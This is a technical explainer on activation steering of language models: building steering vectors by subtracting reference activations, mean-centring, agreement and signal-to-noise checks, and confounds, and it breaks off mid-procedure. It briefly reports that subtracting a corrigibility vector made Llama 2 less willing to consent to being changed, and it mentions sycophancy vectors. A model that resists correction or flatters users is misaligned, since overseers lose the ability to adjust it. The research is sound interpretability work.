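# Steering a language model toward a concept that has no clear opposite

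## How steering vectors are made, and what the opposite does in the recipe

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. Someone who wants a model to sound warmer, or to stop flattering its users, can use steering instead of rewriting the prompt or changing the model's weights through further training. Researchers usually find the vector by running the model on text that shows the concept they want and on text that shows its opposite, then subtracting the second internal state from the first.

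The recipe suits concepts that come in opposite pairs, such as positive and negative sentiment. A pirate accent, a fantasy story or an honest answer has no single opposite, but whoever builds the vector must still choose something to subtract, and that choice affects what the vector does.

### Activations and the steering operation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, the open Meta model studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer uses the surrounding text to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the token's list. This running sum is called the residual stream, and a token's list at a given layer is called its activation. After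 the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Since every layer works by adding to the running sum, an outsider can add to it too. Steering at one layer is the operation

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, a number that sets how hard to push. The later layers receive h' and process it as they would any other activation. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. A very large α ruins the text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, got broken sentences about "my wedding" from one vector at a strength of 100.

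### From one pair of words to hundreds of questions

The earliest version of the subtraction recipe, also from Turner and colleagues, uses the words "Love" and "Hate". They padded the two prompts to equal length, ran each through GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1,600 numbers per activation, and saved the activations entering a chosen layer. They then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the result by the steering strength, and added it to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The paper's gallery shows the most compelling of three tries, so examples like this one illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

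Two words also differ in accidental ways, in how common they are for instance, and a single subtraction keeps every accident. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other copy ends with the letter of the opposite answer. In a question about corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people change it), the user proposes to make the model speak in more slang and asks for its consent; option A consents and option B declines. The researchers record the activation a at the answer letter in both copies and compute the mean difference:

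v = (1/n) Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻) ]

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two copies of question i and n is the number of questions. They then add v at every token after the user's prompt. On 50 fresh questions, adding the corrigibility vector to Llama 2 13B Chat at a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The same recipe did almost nothing for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear: adding that vector moved the score from 0.63 to 0.60, slightly the wrong way.

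Braun points out that the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the same vector comes from averaging all the positive activations, averaging all the negative ones, and subtracting the second average from the first. The formula therefore doesn't need pairs, which is important for concepts that lack an opposite. It needs a target set of examples that show the concept and a reference set of examples to subtract, which together make up the contrast set. Pairing is one careful way to choose a reference set. Anyone who cannot write pairs can choose one another way, though the choice may be a poor one.

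### What the subtraction accomplishes

The opposite has two jobs. It cancels whatever the two texts share, and it fixes which property remains.

Cancelling matters because activations are all offset from zero in roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the average activation of a target set as a concept part plus a shared part, with the quirks of individual texts averaging out. They showed that the shared part can badly obscure the concept. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and listed the tokens whose own vectors best matched each average. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average over general text, which they called mean-centring,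 the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

Subtracting a reference activation cancels the displacement common to all text, and the choice of reference fixes which other properties remain. As a made-up example, suppose an activation held only three numbers: the strength of feeling in the text, its pleasantness, and that displacement. Let "Love" be (8, 5, 40), "Hate" (8, −5, 40) and a blank space (0, 0, 40). Subtracting the blank space from "Love" leaves (8, 5, 0), which is mostly strength of feeling, a property hateful text also has. Subtracting "Hate" instead leaves (0, 10, 0), which is only pleasantness.

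Something like this may explain a failure that Turner and colleagues report. When they subtracted a blank space from "Love", the steered GPT-2 XL was still abusive ("you're a jerk"), though this is one continuation at one setting. They list the vector as ineffective. A blank space can still be a good reference. Steering with "weddings" minus a blank space brought wedding words into more than 90% of continuations at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. Perhaps a topic needs only the cancelling, while a sentiment needs a reference that shares its intensity. Even love has no unique opposite, and Turner and colleagues suggest "hate or indifference". In the toy numbers, indifference would be close to the blank, so subtracting it would give much the same vector.

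Panickssery and colleagues argue that their pairs isolate the intended property, because only the answer letter varies and everything else cancels. But the letter itself also survives the subtraction, as does anything that varies with it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. A vector that had captured the meaning "expected" would now favour the new letter for it, whereas one that had captured the letter would still favour C. Under the original lettering, steering shifted the gap between the wanted and unwanted answers by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the shift towards the old letters was still 3.00, and the shift towards the intended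 meaning was −0.33. So on the norm questions the vectors followed the letters rather than the meaning, even though the subtraction had cancelled nearly everything it should have. On a different set of moral judgements, the vectors tended to follow the meaning.

### Three concepts that resist the recipe

"Talk like a pirate" is a one-sided concept because a text either has it or lacks it, and no named style is its opposite. The natural reference is the same content in plain modern English, which cancels the content very well. What remains is everything that separates a stage pirate from plain prose: nautical words, old-fashioned grammar, rough manners, exclamations, and the act of putting on a voice. Using Shakespearean English as the reference would cancel some of the old-fashioned grammar and the performance, but the vector would then also point away from courtliness, so neither reference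 isolates piracy. The lack of an opposite is also a problem for negative strengths. Subtracting the "Love" minus "Hate" vector should give hate, but nobody can say in advance what a model should sound like when steered away from pirates.

Unlike the pirate, which has no alternative to use as a reference, a story genre has too many. Science fiction is a fair reference for fantasy because both are stories, so the characters and plots they share cancel out. What remains is the difference between fantasy and science fiction, so the vector pushes towards magic and equally away from spaceships. Using sports stories as the reference would leave a different remainder. Encyclopedia articles don't belong to any of these genres, but they aren't stories either, so storytelling doesn't cancel out and the vector may simply make the model narrate.

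Choosing an opposite is difficult even for a concept that has an antonym, if the antonym covers several behaviours. Honesty is an example. Braun illustrates a dataset for honesty with the question "Is the sky often blue?", where "Yes" is the honest answer and "No" is the dishonest one. Both examples contain the same question, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining difference combines truth against falsehood with agreement against denial. A balanced set, in which "No" is the honest answer half the time, averages out the agreement and leaves truth against falsehood. Honesty is different from truth, since a person can say something false by mistake and can mislead with statements that are all true. Lying, bluffing, evading and flattering are each opposites of some part of honesty, and each would produce a different vector.

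### Directions, and why reading a concept is not changing it

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations, so that texts with more of the concept have activations further along it, whatever else the texts contain. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Braun separates a weak form, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. The evidence for the weak form is that simple classifiers find single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along them changes the matching behaviour. The evidence against the strong form is that experiments have found some concepts that a model stores along curves, and others where moving outward along a line leads into a different category instead of more of the same one. Braun thinks the strong form is almost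 certainly false for current language models, but that the weak form is good enough to work with.

The usual measure of whether two directions agree is cosine similarity. It divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means exactly opposite. Unrelated directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√d of zero, so with thousands of dimensions even a small cosine can exceed chance. Braun computed the cosine between each pair's difference and the averaged vector for 36 behaviours. Steering worked more reliably where the individual differences lined up with the average, as one would expect if those behaviours were closer to single directions.

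A vector v can also be used for reading, since its dot product with an activation scores how much of the concept the text contains. A probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, gives a similar score. The standard metric for such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 5 and 2 and two negatives score 3 and 1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every negative above every positive gives 0.

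A vector can detect a concept reliably and still fail to steer a model toward it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". The mean difference between the two kinds of question separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding this vector should have made the model treat a place as unknown, but the model refused less and fabricated more. The vector's cosine with a direction that does produce refusals was −0.06, which is practically chance, since unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions differ from zero by around 0.02. The researchers built a second detecting direction from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, partly because the word lists behind the two directions overlap.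 Steering with this second direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

The likely reason is that reading a concept only requires the information to be present at a layer, while changing the output requires later layers to act on it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a model can carry readable information that plays no causal part in its output. In other cases the same vector works for both. Galeone and colleagues found one that detected whether JSON output was plain or fenced and could also switch the format. They also found that the cosine between a detecting and a controlling direction does not predict which case applies, so a vector has to be tested by steering with it.

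### AxBench as a measuring instrument

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard procedure for testing vectors for hundreds of concepts, most of which have no opposite. It covers 500 concepts per test setting, each given as a short description such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", and grades reading and steering separately. For each concept, a method gets 144 training examples, half positive and half negative.

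GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, writes the benchmark's positive examples. It is given an ordinary instruction and asked to work the concept into its response, if possible without copying words from the concept's description, even if the response becomes somewhat less coherent. The negative examples are the plain answers that the model under test, Gemma 2 in its 2B or 9B size, gives to other instructions with no mention of any concept. The same negatives can therefore be used for every concept, without generating new ones, and a concept such as rental equipment needs no antonym. The negatives represent the model's default behavior, which is what a user of steering wants to change. However, the positives and negatives come from different models answering different instructions, so they differ in more than the concept.

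For the steering grade, the model answers everyday instructions while the vector is active, at 14 different strengths. Each concept has ten instructions, five for picking the best strength and five for grading it. A language model judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. Without the fluency rating, a model could score well with disconnected fragments on the right topics. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

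One of the printed examples asks for an explanation of natural selection while the model expresses "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The answer, which a prompt and not a vector produced, earned 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency:

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 3 / 2 = 1.5

An ordinary average would give 1.67. The gap widens as the ratings grow more uneven, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Another answer to the same request stayed on topic (2) and read passably (1) but left out the concept (0), so its ordinary average is 1 and its AxBench score is 0.

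## Choosing what to subtract when there is no opposite

AxBench reuses a model's plain answers as negative examples for all 500 of its concepts, which reduces the work of testing. Someone who needs only one good vector can fit the reference set to the concept instead, but they first have to decide what kind of concept they have. A useful test is whether a negative steering strength has a clear meaning. For positive sentiment, it should make the model's writing negative. It has no clear meaning for the pirate accent, or for fantasy, where the model should write some other kind of story but the concept doesn't determine which kind.

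### Kinds of concept and kinds of reference

| Kind of concept | Example | References that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-poled: it has two named ends | positive and negative sentiment | the opposite, or neutral text if either end should count as "more" |
| One-sided: present or absent | talking like a pirate | the same text without the concept, neutral text, or the average of general text |
| One of many | fantasy among story genres | the grand mean of the sibling concepts, or the average of general text |
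| Graded: it comes in degrees | confidence | text from the low end of the scale |
| A bundle of behaviours | honesty | none until someone splits it, then whatever suits each part |

Subtracting an opposite cancels the most unrelated content, provided the two sides differ in only one respect. When a concept has no opposite, the closest substitute is the same text without the concept, such as a plain-English version of a pirate text. This is laborious because someone has to write or generate a plain version of every example.

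Neutral text, meaning any text that lacks the concept, saves the work of matching each target example, as do AxBench's shared negatives. But without matching, the topic and format of the target examples remain after the subtraction, along with the concept. General text is a broader sample of the kind of text the model was trained on, so it contains the concept at its ordinary rate.

The grand mean is the average across a concept and its siblings. For story genres, it is the mean of each genre's average activation (fantasy, science fiction, sports and so on), so every genre has equal weight regardless of how many stories it has. Subtracting the grand mean cancels whatever the siblings share, in this case the storytelling.

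For a graded concept such as confidence, subtracting hesitant answers from confident ones can give a usable vector, but comparing only the two extremes doesn't show whether moderately confident answers lie between them. A concept such as honesty combines several parts, each with its own opposite, so it needs to be split into those parts before choosing what to subtract.

The same word can also name different kinds of concept, depending on what the vector is for. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* with three sentences about a film. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" contrasts two verdicts, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" contrasts a verdict with the absence of one. The term "positive sentiment" could describe what either comparison captures.

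A study of conceptors, which replace a single direction with a weighted set of directions, also measured how much the reference matters for an ordinary mean difference. It tested sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five open models. For each concept, it compared a vector computed with the opposite as the reference to one computed with a neutral or absent reference. After activations were pushed equally far along each vector, a fixed classifier that separates the two poles scored the result. On a standardised scale, the score moved towards the positive pole by 0.294 when the reference was the opposite and by 0.055, about a fifth as much, when it was neutral or absent.

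That comparison somewhat favours subtracting the opposite, because the classifier measures only movement from one pole to the other. A vector that made text more opinionated in general would score poorly, even if that was the aim. The scores also measure edited activations, not written text. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had the models write replies, adding a mean difference strengthened the target concept in only 13.4% of comparisons with the unsteered reply, counting ties as failures. Asking for the concept in the prompt succeeded in 74.4%.

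### One concept, four references

A made-up example shows where such differences come from. Suppose an activation holds three numbers: the offset that all text shares, emotional intensity, and positivity. Loving text averages (10, 3, 2), hateful text (10, 3, −2) and neutral text (10, 0, 0). The grand mean of a longer list of emotions, including love and hate, is (10, 2.5, −0.5). Its positivity is slightly negative because the list contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones.

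| Subtracted from love | Resulting vector | Cosine with pure positivity |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (10, 3, 2) | 0.19 |
| hate | (0, 0, 4) | 1.00 |
| neutral text | (0, 3, 2) | 0.55 |
| grand mean of emotions | (0, 0.5, 2.5) | 0.98 |

With nothing subtracted, the offset makes up 88% of the vector's squared length (100 out of 113). The cosine between love and hate is then 0.93, so the vectors for these opposed emotions point in almost the same direction. Real activations have the same problem, which is why *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts a baseline before comparing concepts.

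Subtracting neutral text leaves intensity in the vector, as subtracting the blank space did earlier. A hate vector built the same way is (0, 3, −2), and its cosine with the love vector is 0.38. Adding the love vector therefore also steers the model partly towards hate. This is consistent with the low score for neutral references in the five-model comparison, since intensity does not raise the score from a classifier that separates positive from negative text.

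Subtracting hate from love leaves only positivity, (0, 0, 4), which may not be enough to produce love. Adding half of that difference to neutral text gives (10, 0, 2), which is pleasant but flat, while adding love minus neutral gives (10, 3, 2), which is love. In general, adding a mean difference at a strength of 1 moves the average of the reference set to the average of the target set, so it helps to choose a reference that resembles what the model would write without steering. Hate is a good reference if the model is likely to be hateful, and bland text is better if it is likely to be bland.

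*AutoLexSteer* (2026) applies this idea to single words, using the word to be replaced as the reference. It builds vectors that change a model's next word to a target word, such as "bank", in contexts where the model would otherwise have written a source word, such as "treasury".

Subtracting the grand mean removes most of the intensity, because most emotions are intense, and keeps what distinguishes love from the others. The result depends on which emotions are on the list. If they were all pleasant, with an average of (10, 1.5, 2.5), the subtraction would leave (0, 1.5, −0.5), a vector that would make text more intense and slightly less pleasant. Anyone who uses a grand mean should therefore choose the siblings as carefully as the target examples.

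Subtracting a concept's opposite gives the same direction as subtracting the average of the two. If love is (10, 3, 2) and hate is (10, 3, −2), their average is (10, 3, 0). Love minus that average is (0, 0, 2), which has the same direction as love minus hate and half the length. On a longer list of K concepts, including the target in the average doesn't change the direction either. It only shortens the vector, to (K − 1)/K of the length it would have if the average covered the other concepts alone.

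The coordinates assume that love and hate are two ends of one scale, but a real model may not represent them that way. In the blog post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) points out that if they are separate features, subtracting hate from love both adds love and removes hate. Sometimes this is useful. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 Small continues a story that opens with a boy kicking a football. With a vector for fantasy minus sports, the boy goes to a lake and meets a magical creature. The vector pushes the story away from the prompt's subject as well as towards the new genre, though a single hand-picked continuation can't show how much each push contributed.

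### Mean-centring

Mean-centring suits people who have examples of a concept and nothing to compare them with. Jorgensen and colleagues derive it by writing the activation of the i-th target text as a sum:

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + εᵢ

Here f is the direction of the concept, αᵢ is how strongly text i shows it, b is the offset shared by all text, and εᵢ is noise, which covers everything peculiar to that one text. Averaging over n texts gives

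(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ = ᾱf + b + (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ

where ᾱ is the average of the αᵢ. If the noise terms are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks towards zero as n grows, which leaves ᾱf + b. The average activation over a broad sample of training text approximates b. Subtracting it leaves ᾱf, which is the concept's direction multiplied by a number. The number affects only the length of the vector, and the steering strength sets the length anyway.

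The assumption that the noise cancels holds only if the target texts have nothing in common besides the concept. For the blog post, ojorgensen had ChatGPT write 200 fantasy stories of about eight lines each. Every xᵢ then shares the properties of being short, being a story and sounding like ChatGPT. These properties don't average out, even with more examples of the same sort, so the method counts them as part of f.

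The general text can also cause problems if its format differs from that of the target examples. If the target examples are chat replies and the general text consists of web pages, the difference between chat and web pages stays in the vector. Some fantasy in the general text is harmless. If it adds βf to the general average, the subtraction gives (ᾱ − β)f, which still points the same way as long as the target set contains more fantasy.

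The derivation takes the offset b as given. In the blog post, ojorgensen guesses that models have one because it preserves differences in how strongly a concept is present. Before a layer reads an activation, the model rescales it to a standard length. Without an offset, activations for weak and strong love would point in the same direction, so rescaling would make them identical. Adding a large constant to both makes them point in different directions, so they remain distinct after rescaling.

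The experiments on mean-centring date from 2023 and used models that are now old and small. Jorgensen and colleagues cut fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in half and had GPT-2 Small continue them while steering it towards a different genre. They counted word stems that occurred in only one of the three story collections. Steering made words from the new genre more frequent and words from the original genre less frequent. This shows that the method can steer among several alternatives without anyone naming an opposite, though word counts don't measure whether the stories still made sense.

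General text may not be the best reference for a genre, because subtracting its average leaves features of storytelling in the vector. The blog post compares two references for sports stories in GPT-2 XL. After subtracting the general average, the tokens that best matched the vector included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which could come from any dramatic scene. After subtracting the average over stories of different genres, they included "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". Subtracting the story average was clearly better here, but the advantage may vary. In the later paper, subtracting only the general average from sports stories produced "victorious" and "cheering".

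The toxicity experiment shows that the choice of target set can matter as much as the choice of reference. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small the first half of toxic internet comments and steered how it finished them. One vector's target set was loving text written by GPT-3.5, and the other's was ordinary non-toxic comments. The researchers subtracted the general average from both. The loving vector produced the least toxic and most positive text of all the methods they compared, including the "Love" minus "Hate" vector of Turner and colleagues. The non-toxic vector also reduced toxicity, but it didn't make the text much more positive. Toxicity has no clear opposite here, because text can be non-toxic without being loving. A company that wants its model to stop insulting people probably wants the non-toxic vector, even though the loving one scored better.

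The concept in the last experiment was a task, which hardly has an opposite. When a model reads several examples of countries followed by their capitals, its activations come to represent the task. Adding the average of these activations to the model's activations on a bare prompt such as "England:" can make it answer "London". The researchers tried six such tasks in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the uncentred average and 45.7% with the mean-centred one. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French.

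Mean-centring helped at only some layers of GPT-J. The researchers expected it to help most where the activations were furthest off-centre, but the measured offset didn't predict which layers would benefit. The derivation explains why subtracting an average can help, but something else evidently affects how much it helps.

### Subtracting the average of unrelated words

More recent work often replaces general text with a short list of words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model notices when someone adds a concept to its activations, which requires many concept vectors made in the same way. The procedure prompts the model with "Tell me about" followed by each of 50 random words. For each one, it records the activation just before the reply begins and subtracts the average activation for the other words. This is close to subtracting a grand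 mean, with siblings that have nothing in common except being words.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* uses the same 100 baseline words for every concept, as AxBench does with its negatives. The words range from concrete objects such as "gondola" to abstractions such as "knowledge". *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026) used nearly the same method, with 99 baseline words and the prompt "Here is a word:".

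That study also fixes a problem with the steering strength. Changing the reference changes the length of a vector as well as its direction. In the emotion example, love minus hate has a length of 4 and love minus the grand mean a length of about 2.5, so the same strength pushes harder with one than with the other. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* therefore scales each vector v to a length of 1, written v̂, and measures r, the median length of the model's own activations at that layer. Steering then adds

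αrv̂

so that a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation, and a strength of 4 adds one four times as long. Someone comparing several references for the same concept needs a correction of this kind, or the longest vector may look best simply because it pushes hardest.

A word list is a reasonable reference for things that a noun can name, but it is less suitable for behaviour. A vector built from the word "flattery" may well make a model talk about flattery without making it flatter anyone. For concrete nouns such as "Trumpets" and "Satellites", *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) subtracts the average of 50 baseline words. For more complex concepts, it uses 20 sentences that show the concept and 20 that show a contrasting one.

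Even for nouns, the average removes only what all the words share. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) followed the word-average procedure for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The direction along which the resulting vectors varied most accounted for 18.4% of the variance. It was nearly parallel to another direction whose matching tokens included "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. So a vector for "bread" probably also records how definite bread is, compared with a notion such as justice. Subtracting the average of a hundred words can't remove a property like that, because it differs from word to word. Using a list of words as concrete as "bread" would remove more of it.

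### Checking a contrast set before steering

Different references give different vectors, and testing each one by generating text takes time. A cheaper check is to measure whether the examples in a contrast set agree on a direction at all. If the examples come in pairs, let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and let v be the average of all the differences. Then

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Δᵢ, v)

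If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0). Each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with that average, so the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which points in the same direction, but the agreement is only 0.32. Most of each difference cancels out in the average, so the resulting vector describes neither pair well.

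This score predicted reliable steering across Braun's 36 behaviours, with 250 pairs for each. Cancellation also makes the average difference shorter than the individual ones. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, the agreement would equal one divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

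Small contrast sets inflate the agreement score, because each difference is included in the average it is compared with. Ten unrelated differences of equal length would have an agreement of about 0.32, and 250 of them about 0.06, since chance agreement falls as 1/√n. Computing v from half of the pairs and the cosines from the other half removes this bias. Sample size also affects the vector itself. Braun found that for most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and that vectors for more steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs.

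The agreement score has a drawback for concepts without opposites, which is that it depends on how the examples are paired. The vector itself doesn't, but a target set of pirate speech and a reference set of unrelated neutral sentences have no natural pairs. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a signal-to-noise ratio that needs none:

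SNR = |v|² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

The numerator is the squared length of the mean difference. The denominator is the variance of the target set's activations, summed over all dimensions (tr Σ⁺), plus the same sum for the reference set (tr Σ⁻). The ratio is high when the two means are far apart compared with the spread of the examples around them.

They compared both scores with steerability, defined as how fast the model's preference for the wanted answer rises as the steering strength increases. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the correlation with steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 for agreement and from 0.69 to 0.82 for the signal-to-noise ratio. Both scores remained good predictors after the researchers accounted for differences between datasets and between layers. Braun's result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one old model.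 However, all of these tests measured the choice between two given answers, so they do not show whether the scores predict how well a vector steers free writing.

### What high and low agreement can hide

If agreement predicts steering, rewriting the examples so that they agree more might help. Braun tried something close to this by building vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. Some formats appended the answer letter, as in the original recipe. Others added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, or five worked examples of it, and some combined these. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that vectors from repeated large samples in a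 single format have cosines above 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between formats.

Yet the seven vectors steered about equally well. Every format had a positive effect on average, none was consistently the best, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy with the others. Depending on the format, 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents a behaviour and only slightly on the wording of the prompts. However, all the test questions used the appended-letter format, which may have favoured vectors built from that format.

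The formats with instructions or worked examples raised the agreement score, sometimes dramatically. When these formats left out the answer letter, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set for most behaviours. But steering didn't improve. Agreement probably rose anyway because every target example now contained text encouraging the behaviour and every reference example contained text discouraging it. This added a consistent difference to every pair, which raises agreement whether or not it has anything to do with the behaviour.

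In the example with low agreement, suppose the concept differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and every target text also ends in an exclamation mark, which adds 10 in a third dimension. The differences become (1, 3, 10) and (1, −3, 10), and their average is (1, 0, 10). Agreement rises from 0.32 to 0.96, although the vector now represents almost entirely punctuation. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises, because the two averages have moved apart while the spread within each set has stayed the same.

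Bhattarai and Alhanai tested both scores on artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The scores correlated strongly with how close the mean difference came to that direction, at 0.91 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 for agreement. However, the noise in the target and reference sets came from the same distribution, so only the concept differed systematically between them. In real text, length, tone or format may also differ, so a high score means that the two sets differ consistently but doesn't identify the difference.

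Low agreement can be misleading too. Balancing "Yes" and "No" answers, as in the honesty example, keeps the gap between the two words out of the steering vector. But *TopoSteer* (2026) shows that the gap remains in each individual difference, positive where "Yes" shows the behaviour and negative where "No" does. This splits the differences into two clusters and can lower their agreement with the average. The pairs (1, 3) and (1, −3) could be an example, with the behaviour in the first dimension and the gap between "Yes" and "No" in the second.

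Averaging the "Yes" pairs and the "No" pairs separately can help show why the score is low. In this example, the two averages are (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8, and their shared first component is the behaviour. If the pairs within each half agree closely but the two halves disagree, the answer format is probably lowering the score, and the overall vector may still be worth testing. If the pairs within each half also disagree, the examples probably don't share a single direction, and splitting the concept into narrower behaviours is a better next step than looking for another reference.

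## Finding and removing what else differs between the two sets

Texts written in a pirate's voice tend to mention ships, and the plain reference texts mostly don't, so subtracting one set from the other gives a vector that combines pirate speech with ships. The ships are a confound, which is a systematic difference between the target and reference sets other than the concept itself. A confound can raise the agreement score and the signal-to-noise ratio, as the concept does, so finding one requires either knowing where the examples came from or running a test that separates the confound from the concept.

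### How a confound enters the vector

Suppose, as in the derivation of mean-centring, that each activation is a sum of parts. Besides the shared offset b, a text that shows the concept has a displacement c. Each nuisance j in the text, such as a topic, a format or a writing style, adds its own displacement uⱼ. Let pⱼ⁺ be the share of target examples that contain nuisance j, and pⱼ⁻ the share of reference examples that do. With enough examples for the noise to average out, the target set's average activation is

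b + c + Σⱼ pⱼ⁺uⱼ

and the reference set's is

b + Σⱼ pⱼ⁻uⱼ

Subtracting the second from the first gives the mean difference:

v = c + Σⱼ (pⱼ⁺ − pⱼ⁻)uⱼ

Each nuisance contributes its displacement multiplied by the gap in its frequency between the two sets. A topic that appears in 90% of each set cancels out. If a nuisance is more common in the reference set, the gap is negative and the vector steers the model away from it.

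For example, suppose the concept has a displacement of 1 and a topic has a displacement of 3 at right angles to it. The topic appears in 90% of the target examples and 20% of the reference examples, so it contributes (0.9 − 0.2) × 3 = 2.1 to the vector. The vector is (1, 2.1), with a length of 2.33. Its cosine is 2.1/2.33 = 0.90 with the topic and only 0.43 with the concept.

Increasing the steering strength doesn't help, because it adds 2.1 units of the topic for every unit of the concept. Adding more examples from the same source doesn't help either, because the topic gap between the two sets stays the same. Narrowing that gap to ten percentage points would reduce the topic part to 0.3 units per unit of the concept and raise the vector's cosine with the concept to 0.96.

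The confound also lengthens the vector from 1 to 2.33, so a large difference between the two sets is not a sign of a good vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of this difference with steering quality for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship.

### A planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed training data toward one topic to measure how much damage a topic can do. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups by clustering their activations, and built two training sets of equal size. The balanced set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the skewed set came from one group. They built each vector by subtracting the grand mean.

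Skewing the topics lowered the vector's AxBench score from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2. The vector's cosine with the planted topic was 0.849, close to the 0.90 in the made-up example. The researchers knew the topic's direction, so they could remove it from the vector, which raised the score to 0.583. The skewed examples therefore still contained a usable concept, but the topic had obscured it. The final score is slightly higher than the original 0.565, perhaps because the natural mix of topics was also a little uneven.

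In practice, people rarely know the confound's direction in advance. The researchers' own method, contrastive covariance steering, doesn't require it. Trained on the skewed set without topic labels, it scored 0.543, 88% of its score on the balanced set. Its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

### How contrastive covariance steering works

The method starts with a group of concepts, or classes, and examples of each. It uses the other concepts' examples to identify nuisances, which are variations that don't define the target concept. For instance, if examples of many concepts vary in topic, then topic probably isn't what defines the target concept.

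1. Subtract the grand mean μ_G from the target's average activation μ_t. The result, δ = μ_t − μ_G, is the ordinary grand-mean vector.

2. Measure how far the examples of each class c lie from the grand mean in every direction. Its scatter matrix is S_c = (1/n_c) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_G)(hᵢ − μ_G)ᵀ, where hᵢ is the activation of example i and n_c is the number of examples. For a direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance from the grand mean along w. It is large if the examples are spread out along w, or if the whole class lies to one side.

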